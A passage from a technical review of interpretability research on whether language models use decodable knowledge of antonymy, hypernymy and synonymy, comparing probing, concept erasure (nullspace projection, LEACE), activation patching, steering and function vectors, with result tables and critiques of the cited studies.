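In the newest test, from October 2026, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka replaced words with their dictionary definitions (*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*). This avoids ambiguous words and makes it harder for a model to recognise a pair such as *hot* and *cold* from familiar phrases. The models were given two definitions and had to reply with a digit from 1 to 5, for hypernym, hyponym, antonym, whole or part. An answer counted only if the model was also right when the definitions were in the opposite order.

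The dataset has 3,069 pairs of senses in five languages, including 2,332 hypernym pairs and only 78 antonym pairs. It leaves out synonyms because they share a definition. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 17 models, first without examples in the prompt and then with five. The last row is for a classifier with a bilinear term, trained on another model's embeddings of the definitions.

| Model | Antonyms | Hypernyms | Replies in the right format |
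|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .72, .46 | .72, .51 | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | .44, .48 | .68, .54 | 100%, 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | .57, .67 | .71, .69 | 99%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | .36, .54 | .60, .66 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | .05, .31 | .05, .00 | 19%, 22% |
| Trained classifier | .24 | .49 | – |

No model's overall score exceeded 0.5, and the paper concludes that current models have limited knowledge of semantic relations. But that score includes the part–whole relation, on which no model scored above 0.20. On antonyms and hypernyms, the best models did much better than the classifier, even though it had thousands of labelled examples.

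The results also depend heavily on the format. Gemma 4 12B replied with a valid digit only about a fifth of the time, so its low score is almost uninformative about hypernymy. Adding five examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's scores by more than 0.2 but raised Qwen's, and the examples are unlikely to have removed knowledge from one model and added it to the other. The researchers also turned off reasoning, the written working that many current models produce before answering, so the scores describe immediate answers and may understate what the models can work out.

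When a model got a hypernym pair right in only one order, it usually (68% of the time without examples) gave the same label in both. Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka take this as a sign that models treat hypernymy as symmetric, and link it to the weak evidence of direction that Cao and colleagues found with their bilinear probe. A preference for one answer digit would have the same effect. EuroLLM 22B, for example, answered "hyponym" to 83% of the questions without examples, and a model that gives this answer in both orders of a hypernym pair is right in exactly one. EuroMoE answered "antonym" 99% of the time when it had examples, so it was probably right in both orders on nearly every antonym pair, but its F1 score for antonyms was only 0.05. Repeating the test with the digits reassigned would show how much of the apparent symmetry comes from a preference for particular digits.

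### Do probe scores predict answers?

If probes found the information that models use, models with better probe scores should give better answers. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They then tested the models themselves on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

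For each kind of probe, they fitted a line

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

The steepest slope was 0.133, so a model whose probe scored 10 points higher would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the three slopes differed significantly from zero, and the probe scores explained at most about 5% of the variation between models. The relationship was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words like *herself* and the nouns they refer to. This may be a coincidence, since a control probe that predicted distances between GloVe vectors also correlated with one of the grammatical tests.

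The models' overall BLiMP scores are fairly close together, so a relationship between models is harder to detect. Comparing individual sentences avoids this problem. On four difficult sets of sentences, the researchers checked whether the probe found the one grammatical link that seemed most relevant to the choice. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If a probe is right on 60% of items and a model on 70%, they will agree on 54% even if their errors are unrelated (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The observed agreement is therefore about what chance would produce, which means the grammar probes mostly fail the check on shared errors described earlier.

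Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment for synonymy, antonymy and hypernymy. A rough comparison is possible between Diera and Scherp's probe results for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 8B's answers to the prompts that worked best for it in Cao, Yamada and colleagues' test.

| Relation | Probe accuracy, best layer | Correct first answers, best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Hyponym | 0.84 | 0.30 |
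| Hypernym | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Synonym | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Antonyms come first in both columns, but the other three relations are in the opposite order. The tasks are very different, because the probe chooses among five labels and the model has to produce a word from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Even the agreement on antonyms could come from familiar phrases, which would help both the probe and the model.

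Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared text-only models with versions that had further training on images. The versions trained on images often did better on text questions that required knowing which things are kinds of others. But the researchers found no significant difference in the models' knowledge of categories, only in how the models represented the questions. So a model's answers about hypernyms can improve while its underlying knowledge stays much the same.

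Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied words such as *mouse* in two senses. In three models, the activations for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together in the late ones, while next-word predictions differed most at the end. Cosine similarity in the late layers therefore understated a difference that affected the output. The size of the final difference is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only word pairs with clearly different predictions. They also did not train a probe, which might have separated the senses in every layer.

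### When the probe and the answer disagree

Sometimes a probe labels a pair correctly but the model answers wrongly. Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe on BERT's activations that reached 92.8% accuracy when it had seen the categories in training, while BERT's own singular answers were right 67.5% of the time. The two tasks differ, so the gap does not measure unused knowledge. The model may have the information but not use it for that question, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it. The probe may also have learned something that the model never computes, such as a detector for each category.

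When a probe can decode a relation but the model answers questions about it incorrectly, the prompt may be at fault, or the model may not use the relation for this task. To find out which, a researcher should first check that the model can handle the format, using easy pairs and several wordings, and compare probabilities for the allowed answers only. If the model then answers correctly, the prompt was the problem. If it still fails, the relation is decodable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it for this task. The model might use the relation for another task, such as spotting a contradiction.

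In the opposite case, the model answers correctly and the probe fails. The model must have had enough information to produce the answer, so the failed probe does not show that the information is missing. For a yes-or-no question, this follows from how the model produces its output. Let h be the final activation at the end of the prompt, and g(yes) and g(no) the output vectors of the two answers. The model prefers "yes" when

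h·g(yes) > h·g(no), or equivalently h·(g(yes) − g(no)) > 0

Comparing the model's logits for "yes" and "no" is equivalent to applying a linear probe with weights g(yes) − g(no) to its final activations, where g(x) is the unembedding vector for token x. If the model is right on 90% of the pairs, this probe is too. A trained probe that does much worse on the same activations must have had too little training data or poor settings. A failure is more informative if the probe uses an earlier layer, or activations from separate sentences for the two words. The model may work out the relation only in later layers, or only when both words are in the prompt.

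A probe that succeeds on activations from the end of a question may only be detecting the answer that the model is about to give. Even if that answer is correct, the model may not have worked out the relation, since it could have recalled the phrase "a robin is a bird" or used the article *an* as a cue. A better test is to ask the model about word pairs that rarely occur together, in both orders and in several wordings, and to record the probe's label and the model's answer for each pair.

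## Evidence from removing the decoded information

A probe's predictions can match a model's answers even if the information it decodes doesn't produce those answers. Erasure tests this more directly. Researchers edit the activations so that a chosen kind of classifier can no longer predict the label, then run the rest of the model on the edited activations. If the model uses the information an antonymy probe decodes, erasing it should make the model worse at questions about opposites, and should reduce performance more than a random deletion of the same size.

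### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that removes the information that linear classifiers use, one classifier at a time.

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w on the activations h.
2. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along w:

   h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

After the edit, w·h′ is zero for every word pair, so the classifier gives them all the same score. A new classifier trained on the edited activations often still beats guessing, because other directions also correlate with the label. The process is therefore repeated until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.

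With more than two classes, each round removes one direction per class. The name comes from the nullspace of a classifier, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero.

The team tested the method on GloVe vectors of words with strong male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still separated the two groups with 85.0% accuracy, so most of the information remained in a nonlinear form.

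### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) proves that erasure prevents every linear classifier from achieving a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if it leaves every class with the same average activation.

One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss such as the one used to train most probes, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average activation. If all the class averages are equal, the classifier does no better than it would if every activation were that average, in which case it would have to give the same answer for every input.

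An eraser therefore has to make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest possible average squared change:

r(h) = h − S⁻¹PS(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. S rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. For K classes this removes at most K − 1 directions. With two classes, the formula reduces to

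r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together.

The four points below come from an example in the paper, with invented word-class labels added. The first number is 1 for adjectives and −1 for nouns. The second number is the first plus 1 for antonyms and the first minus 1 for synonyms.

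| Word pairs | Original | Nullspace projection, round 1 | Round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, adjectives | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Synonyms, adjectives | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Antonyms, nouns | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Synonyms, nouns | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
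| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best linear classifier subtracts the first number from the second, so w = (−1, 1). Removing that direction leaves the antonyms averaging (0.5, 0.5) and the synonyms (−0.5, −0.5), so a new classifier can still get three of the four groups right. A second round of removal erases everything, including the difference between adjectives and nouns.

Mean projection deletes the direction between the class averages, which here means deleting the second number. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed the other words' positions less. LEACE also uses the first number to restore part of the second. For these points, δ is (0, 2), and the formula replaces the second number with a copy of the first.

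The guarantee covers only average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes when their average scores are equal. Suppose three antonym pairs score −1, −1 and 2, and three synonym pairs all score 0. Both classes average 0, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six pairs correctly.

For word relations, the restriction to linear classifiers matters even more. In the robin and hammer puzzle, the concatenated vectors of the true and false pairs have the same average, so LEACE would leave them unchanged, although a bilinear probe can separate them perfectly.

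### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, were the first to use nullspace projection to test what BERT relies on. They removed six grammatical and semantic properties from its final activations, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed as many random directions as they had removed for each property.

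| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
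| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Most of the accuracy loss in the first row comes from removing so many directions. Removing grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and word accuracy fell by 87 points. Removing as many random directions lowered it by 82. The result for 12 parts of speech is much more convincing, because accuracy fell by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions.

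In a further control, the team attached the correct label to each edited activation and retrained the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the label alone could compensate for the removal. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, which means the removal had also destroyed other information.

The errors were also the kind that removing part-of-speech information should cause. When the researchers hid the words and removed this information, BERT replaced *and* with *rotate*, for example, and *of* with *say*. At 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

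But this evidence is weaker than it looks at the last layer, where an activation that identifies the predicted word usually also identifies its part of speech. Deleting part of speech there removes some of the information about which word BERT predicts, whether or not BERT used part of speech to make the prediction.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but unused, though only at BERT's final layer. Probes found them far more often than chance, yet removing them there slightly improved word prediction. When words were masked, removing the boundaries from the middle layers made prediction somewhat worse.

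Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with the effect of removal. They report a rank correlation of 8.5, presumably a percentage, with a p-value of 0.871. I don't think six properties are enough to support this conclusion, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure when one label covers 86% of the data. If we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. If we also count only the part of the drop that exceeds the drop from random removal, the correlation is about 0.5. The phrase boundaries show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses a property, but these data don't establish whether accuracy and use tend to go together.

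### Removing part of speech with LEACE

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech test on BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 directions and still left some linear information about part of speech, while LEACE deleted 17 and left none. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so any conclusion about where BERT uses part of speech depended on the erasure method.

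Because LEACE changes the activations so little, the researchers could also apply it to the input of every layer. They fitted the erasers one layer at a time, each on activations that the earlier erasures had already changed. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an older eraser that also equalises the class averages but distorts the activations more.

| Model | Unedited | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
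|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The paper calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. Some reliance seems very likely, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing part of speech cannot explain that by itself, so the edits must also have damaged something else. The random control also matches only the number of deleted directions. Random directions probably contain much less of the variation in the activations than part-of-speech directions do, so a fairer control would change the activations by as much as removing part of speech does.

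### How erasure can mislead

Erasing information about a relation can make a model seem to use that relation when it doesn't, because the eraser also deletes other information that helps a linear classifier predict the label, such as part of speech. If the model then fails on opposites, the cause may be the loss of part-of-speech information.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma made a similar general argument against probe-based removal in 2022. According to *LEACE*, they showed in theory and in experiments that nullspace projection needlessly damages useful parts of the activation that are unrelated to the concept.

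Erasing a relation can also have no effect on a model that uses it. The information may survive in nonlinear form, as gender did in the GloVe vectors, or at another position in the prompt. If a researcher erases antonymy only at the last token of a question about *hot* and *cold*, later layers can still compare the two words again. Elazar and colleagues saw this kind of recovery when they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, whereas removal from the later layers lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

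### How reliable are the edits?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, defend causal probing in general but not erasure. They object that Kumar's team and others tested whether a model *could* be retrained to use a property after its removal, whereas interpreting an existing model requires knowing whether it already uses the property. They add that the earlier criticism covered only linear removal, not edits that change a property's value.

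They compared six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was whether the subject (*boy*) is singular or plural. They used separate probes, trained on other data, to measure each edit's completeness and selectivity. *Completeness* is how close the probe's output for the target property came to the intended output, which for erasure is equal probabilities for singular and plural. *Selectivity*, which Hewitt and Liang define differently, is how little the output changed for another property, whether the nearby noun (*keys*) is singular or plural. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two.

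| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Nullspace projection | Linear, erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These results are for the last layer. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, and the two erasers were the least reliable at nearly every depth. FGSM's low selectivity fits a warning in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that more powerful edits may do more collateral damage, which makes it harder to tell what caused any change in behaviour.

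AlterRep uses the same classifiers as nullspace projection but pushes each activation to the other side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores so much lower because its result matches no real sentence. One can replace *boy* with *boys*, but English has no noun without a number. The same problem would arise with word relations, since no prompt about *hot* and *cold* leaves open whether they are opposites.

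However, their completeness score may underrate erasure. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every edited activation, its output contains no information about the subject, but the score is only 0.2. A low score can therefore mean that the probe performs poorly on unfamiliar activations rather than that the information survived. Training new probes on the edited activations would distinguish these two explanations. The comparison also did not include LEACE.

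Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) used the same measures on Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*. They reported that a method with no probe was more reliable, and argued that a probe's boundary may not match the model's own. But their method changes the activation specifically to raise the score of a chosen word, so the model then outputting that word is not evidence that it uses the property.

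### Concept Energy

One can also measure how sensitive a model's training loss is to the directions a probe uses, without making an edit that might produce unfamiliar activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* does this with a measure called Concept Energy. Let g be the gradient of the next-word loss at an activation, which shows how the loss responds to tiny changes in each direction. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the probe's subspace, the share of the squared gradient inside it is

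π = Σ|Uᵀg|² / Σ|g|²

where the sums run over many positions in a text. Concept Energy compares this share with the share for a control probe trained on random labels. If both probes use the same number of directions, it equals log₂(π_real / π_control), so shares of 4% and 1% give a value of 2.

The researchers followed 12 concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. The concepts included broad noun categories, such as animals and food, which are closer to hypernymy than part of speech is. In the larger model, the energy for noun categories peaked early in training and then declined, though it stayed positive. Probes could still decode the categories well at the end of training, so a concept can stay decodable while the loss becomes less concentrated on the directions that encode it.

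This does not show that the model stopped using noun categories, and the paper warns against citing the measure as evidence of use. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. When a model predicts a word correctly with near certainty, the gradient is close to zero, even if deleting the noun's category would ruin the prediction.

The claim that energy usually peaks before decodability rises fastest also depends on how the peak is defined. It held for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger when the peak was defined as the earliest clear one, but for only 4 in each model when it was defined as the point at which half the total energy had accumulated.

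### A near miss for hypernymy

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) come close to testing hypernymy in this way in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*. They used 14 relations from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, including IsA. A typical prompt was "A laser is a [blank] which creates coherent light", with *device* as the answer. For each relation, they trained a nonlinear probe on the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, changed the activation at the blank to reverse the probe's decision, and recorded which predicted words changed. Since the models compute the missing word from that activation alone, no later layer could rebuild the relation.

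The score is higher when a model's predictions change after an edit that targets the relation in the prompt and stay the same after edits that target the other 13. BERT averaged 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. The paper compares these averages with 0.071, the score of a model whose predictions always change. But a model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14, or 0.93, without using any relation. BERT's average implies that edits aimed at the wrong relations changed between 59% and 67% of its predictions. The edits were therefore far from specific, and the score provides little evidence about whether BERT uses hypernymy.

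### An erasure test for word relations

*LEACE* calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, with a check that behaviour changes in the expected way. Antonymy would be a good candidate. The main difficulty is to avoid erasing the answer instead of the relation. If the correct answer for every antonym pair is "yes", erasing antonymy from the final activation makes the average preference for "yes" over "no" the same for antonyms and synonyms, because that preference is a linear function of the activation. The model would then fail regardless of how it had found the answer. The following test could avoid this problem.

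1. Use matched antonym and synonym pairs and a lemma-disjoint split, as for a probe.
2. Ask two questions about each pair, whether the words have opposite meanings and whether they have similar meanings. Each relation then calls for "yes" half the time.
3. Fit LEACE to the relation on the training pairs, over both questions together. Apply it at one layer, then at every layer from there on, and at every position from the second word onwards.
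4. Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, at that layer and later ones, to see whether the relation is gone and stays gone. Check that probes for part of speech and for each word's own meaning still work.
5. Repeat with random directions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount, and with an eraser fitted to shuffled labels.
6. Give the edited model questions about antonyms, about hypernyms and about single words. Then erase hypernymy instead and ask the same questions.

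If the model uses the antonymy information, erasing it should make the model confuse opposites with synonyms but still answer correctly that a robin is a bird and that *hot* describes temperature. Erasing the hypernymy information should make it fail on questions like the one about the robin but still distinguish opposites from synonyms. If both erasures harm all the answers equally, general damage to the model is the likelier explanation. If neither has any effect, the new probes on later layers would show whether the model had rebuilt the erased information.

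## Evidence from changing the relation inside the model

Erasure removes information from a model's activations. Researchers can also insert different information, which lets them make a more specific prediction that the model's answer should change to a particular new word. Diera and Scherp measured only how their autoencoder edits affected a probe, so those edits don't provide this kind of evidence.

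### Patching and steering

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation at one layer and position, and substitutes it for the matching activation while the model runs on a second prompt. Suppose the first prompt asks whether *hot* and *cold* are opposites and the second asks about *hot* and *warm*. If copying the activation at the end of the first prompt changes the second answer from "no" to "yes", the answer depends on something in that activation, which could be the relation, the identity of the second word, or just the word "yes".

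Steering adds a vector v to the activation, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A steering result should show that the model's own output changes to the predicted word and that a random direction of equal length does not have the same effect.

The second requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, among all edits of length ε to the final activation, the one that most raises the score of *cold* relative to *warm* points along d = g(cold) − g(warm), the difference between the two words' output vectors. This edit shifts the score difference by ε|d| towards *cold*, so a large enough ε always makes *cold* score higher than *warm*, even in a model that doesn't represent opposites. A random edit of the same length in 4,096 dimensions typically changes the difference by only about ε|d|/64. An edit can therefore easily beat the random control just by promoting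 the target word. A stricter control is an edit that promotes the same word without using the relation.

### Moving a word to another category

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues tried to steer the link between a child and its parent category. Their hierarchies cover locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Most items are named entities, such as Tokyo, whose parent is Japan. The organisms come closest to dictionary hypernyms, with chains such as *panther*, *Carnivora* and *mammal*.

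On Llama 3.1 8B, the method works as follows.

1. Record the child's activation s at layer 12 and the parent's activation o at layer 21, averaging over the parent's tokens.
2. For eight examples, calculate how much each number in o would respond to a tiny change in each number in s. The average of these tables of derivatives is a matrix W, which gives the approximate map o ≈ Ws + b.
3. Invert the map. An exact inverse would magnify noise along directions where W has almost no effect, so keep only the 160 strongest directions. Call this approximate inverse W†.
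4. For each parent c, average W†(o − b) over examples with that parent and rescale the result to length 1. This gives v_c, a direction for "belongs to c".

To decode a child's parent, the researchers pick the c with the largest v_c·s. To move the child from parent c to parent c′, they edit the activation at its last token:

h′ = h + 0.085 |h| (v_c′ − v_c)

If the two directions are perpendicular, this adds a vector about 12% as long as the activation. The edit is made at every layer, and the residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total change is large. An edit counts as successful if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

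| Direction, Llama 3.1 8B | Decoding | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of the parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Inverted map | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Random, same length | – | 0.0014 |

The random score is close to 0 instead of 0.5 because the test includes only items whose parent the model already identified correctly, so the old parent starts well ahead and an edit that does nothing leaves it there. The support vector machine is the method most like an ordinary probe because it learns from labelled activations. Its directions steered the model less well than those calculated from the model's derivatives.

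Two further tests make the 0.56 look less impressive. In a separate set of edits, the new parent became the model's top choice in 31.1% of cases, up from 1.0% before the edit. The team also applied the edits to items from a third category, which the edits should not have affected, and 21% of previously correct answers became wrong.

The edit changes the category a word belongs to. The relation stays the same, because the prompt asks for the parent category both before and after the edit. The results support the claim that Llama uses information about a single item, such as "is in Japan", which resembles the category detectors that could explain earlier probing results. They don't show that Llama has a label for hypernymy that it applies to pairs of words.

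The directions are also specific to their domains. A single map for all five domains still decoded parents with an accuracy of 0.66, but its steering score was only 0.36. If the model relied on one general "kind of" direction, sharing the map should have lowered the steering score much less.

Sakata and colleagues also checked whether an edit to the direct parent changes answers about higher levels. After they edited Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, Llama ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region and Africa above Asia as its continent. Among all the places whose continent should have changed, the country changed in 30%, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. At least 33% of these places changed continent without changing country, so a change of country can't explain those new continents. More likely, the direction for "in Morocco" already contains "in Africa".

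### When decoding and steering disagree

The gap between decoding and steering is clearest in Qwen3 14B. For organisms, its decoding accuracy was 0.80, but its steering success rate was only 0.12. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.75 and 0.53 on the same items. Sakata's team interprets the Qwen result as information that a linear method can decode but that has little influence on the model's predictions.

This may be right, but the prompt also matters a great deal. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions, but the team also tried plain sentences that ended in "is a" or "is part of". With these, Llama's average over the five domains was 0.79 for decoding and 0.80 for steering, so the gap disappeared. For organisms on Qwen3 8B, steering rose from 0.41 to 0.63 while decoding fell slightly. A low steering score, like a wrong answer, can therefore result from the question format.

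The layer of the edit matters even more. Editing only layers 1 to 10 of Llama gave a steering score of 0.40, compared with 0.04 for layers 12 to 21 and 0.002 for layers 21 to 30. The method decodes the parent from layer 12, where changing the activation has almost no effect. By that point, attention has probably copied the relevant information to later positions in the prompt, so the model makes little further use of what remains at the child's own token. A researcher who found the best layer for a probe and then edited only from that layer onwards might wrongly conclude that the model never uses the information.

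### Linear relation maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) introduced the method of inverting a map in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, including antonymy of adjectives and "object superclass", which is close to hypernymy. They did not test synonymy.

They estimated a map from the activation of a word such as *big* to the final activation from which GPT-J predicts the answer *small*. They call a map faithful if its top prediction matches GPT-J's for words outside the eight examples used to build it. To test causality, they chose a second word, such as *hot*, and used the inverted map to edit the activation for *big* so that GPT-J would answer *cold*. This test is stricter than the previous study's because the edit affected only one position at one layer and *cold* had to become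 the model's top prediction.

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective antonym | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Object superclass | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

These scores cover only the words that GPT-J answered correctly, about 64 of the 100 adjectives. For the stricter control for promoting a word, the researchers replaced the original activation with the target word's output vector, and this did not reproduce the effect. The results of their edit closely matched those of copying in the real activation for the second word.

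That match also shows that the edit makes the activation for *big* behave like the activation for *hot*, so the model answers as if the question were about *hot*. The request for an opposite comes from the prompt and doesn't change. The causality score of 0.86 is good evidence that GPT-J computes opposites from the part of the activation that the map identifies, but no edit turned an antonym into a synonym or the reverse.

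A matrix can turn each word in an antonym pair into the other. For *giant* and *dwarf*, it can reverse the sign of one coordinate, such as size. Adding a fixed vector cannot do this. If adding a vector a took *big* to *small*, and adding it again took *small* back to *big*, then 2a would be zero and the two words would have the same activation.

The faithfulness of the antonym map could still come from association. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) predicted how faithful such maps would be without specifying the relation. They took derivatives from the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" and measured how highly these ranked the model's answer to the real question. Over 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.74. They infer that a map's success depends largely on what the first item's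 activation already makes available before a relation is specified.

Rohweder and colleagues left out relations between words, because a sentence such as "hot is known for" makes little sense. But if the result extends to antonyms, the map may work because *hot* makes *cold* more prominent in any context. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that maps were more faithful when the two items often occurred together in the training text, as antonyms do.

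If a linear map decodes a relation poorly, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the relation linearly. For facts about people, films and companies, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear maps on more examples and decoded answers where Hernandez's team had reported a lack of linear structure. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that maps without the constant b worked nearly as well for relations between word forms, but did not test whether those maps could steer the model.

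### Function vectors

A prompt can also specify a relation through examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the activations that represent this task. Each attention layer has several heads, which move different information between positions, and the researchers examined each head separately.

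They recorded each attention head's average output at the end of prompts with ten correct antonym pairs. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hides the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If the right answer became more probable, that head's output contained useful information about the task. They repeated this over many tasks and kept the ten heads in GPT-J with the largest average effect. The antonym function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts.

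Adding the vector at layer 9 to a prompt with no examples made GPT-J give the expected antonym 48.2% of the time, counting only words it had answered correctly when given ten examples. Adding the vector also produced antonyms when the prompt was an ordinary sentence.

| Sentence, with a word in place of x | GPT-J | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
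| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most striking because the added vector overrode an explicit request for a synonym. The vector can't simply be promoting one answer, since it has to produce *cold* after *hot* and *small* after *big*. Todd and colleagues also built a substitute vector that favoured the same top 100 words when decoded directly into the vocabulary, but it produced only 4.8% correct antonyms. A substitute that matched the scores across the whole vocabulary reached 39.6%, so most of the effect for antonyms requires only that pattern of word scores. The original vector had almost no effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers computation in the middle layers.

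The synonym vector, by contrast, had little effect on GPT-J, but the model may still have a procedure for synonyms. The dataset accepts only one answer per word, so a model that gave *lively* for *spirited* would be marked wrong because the listed answer is *fiery*. This scoring favours antonyms, since most adjectives have one obvious opposite but several reasonable synonyms.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues replaced antonymy with synonymy inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese, a group of internal features for antonyms was active in all three languages. They suppressed these features and inserted features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym. The model then gave a synonym of *small* in the language of each original prompt. This result is the closest match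 to what we would expect if the model stored the requested relation separately from the word and the language, but it is a demonstration on one example, not a measure of accuracy over many words.

### Recognising a relation and producing a related word

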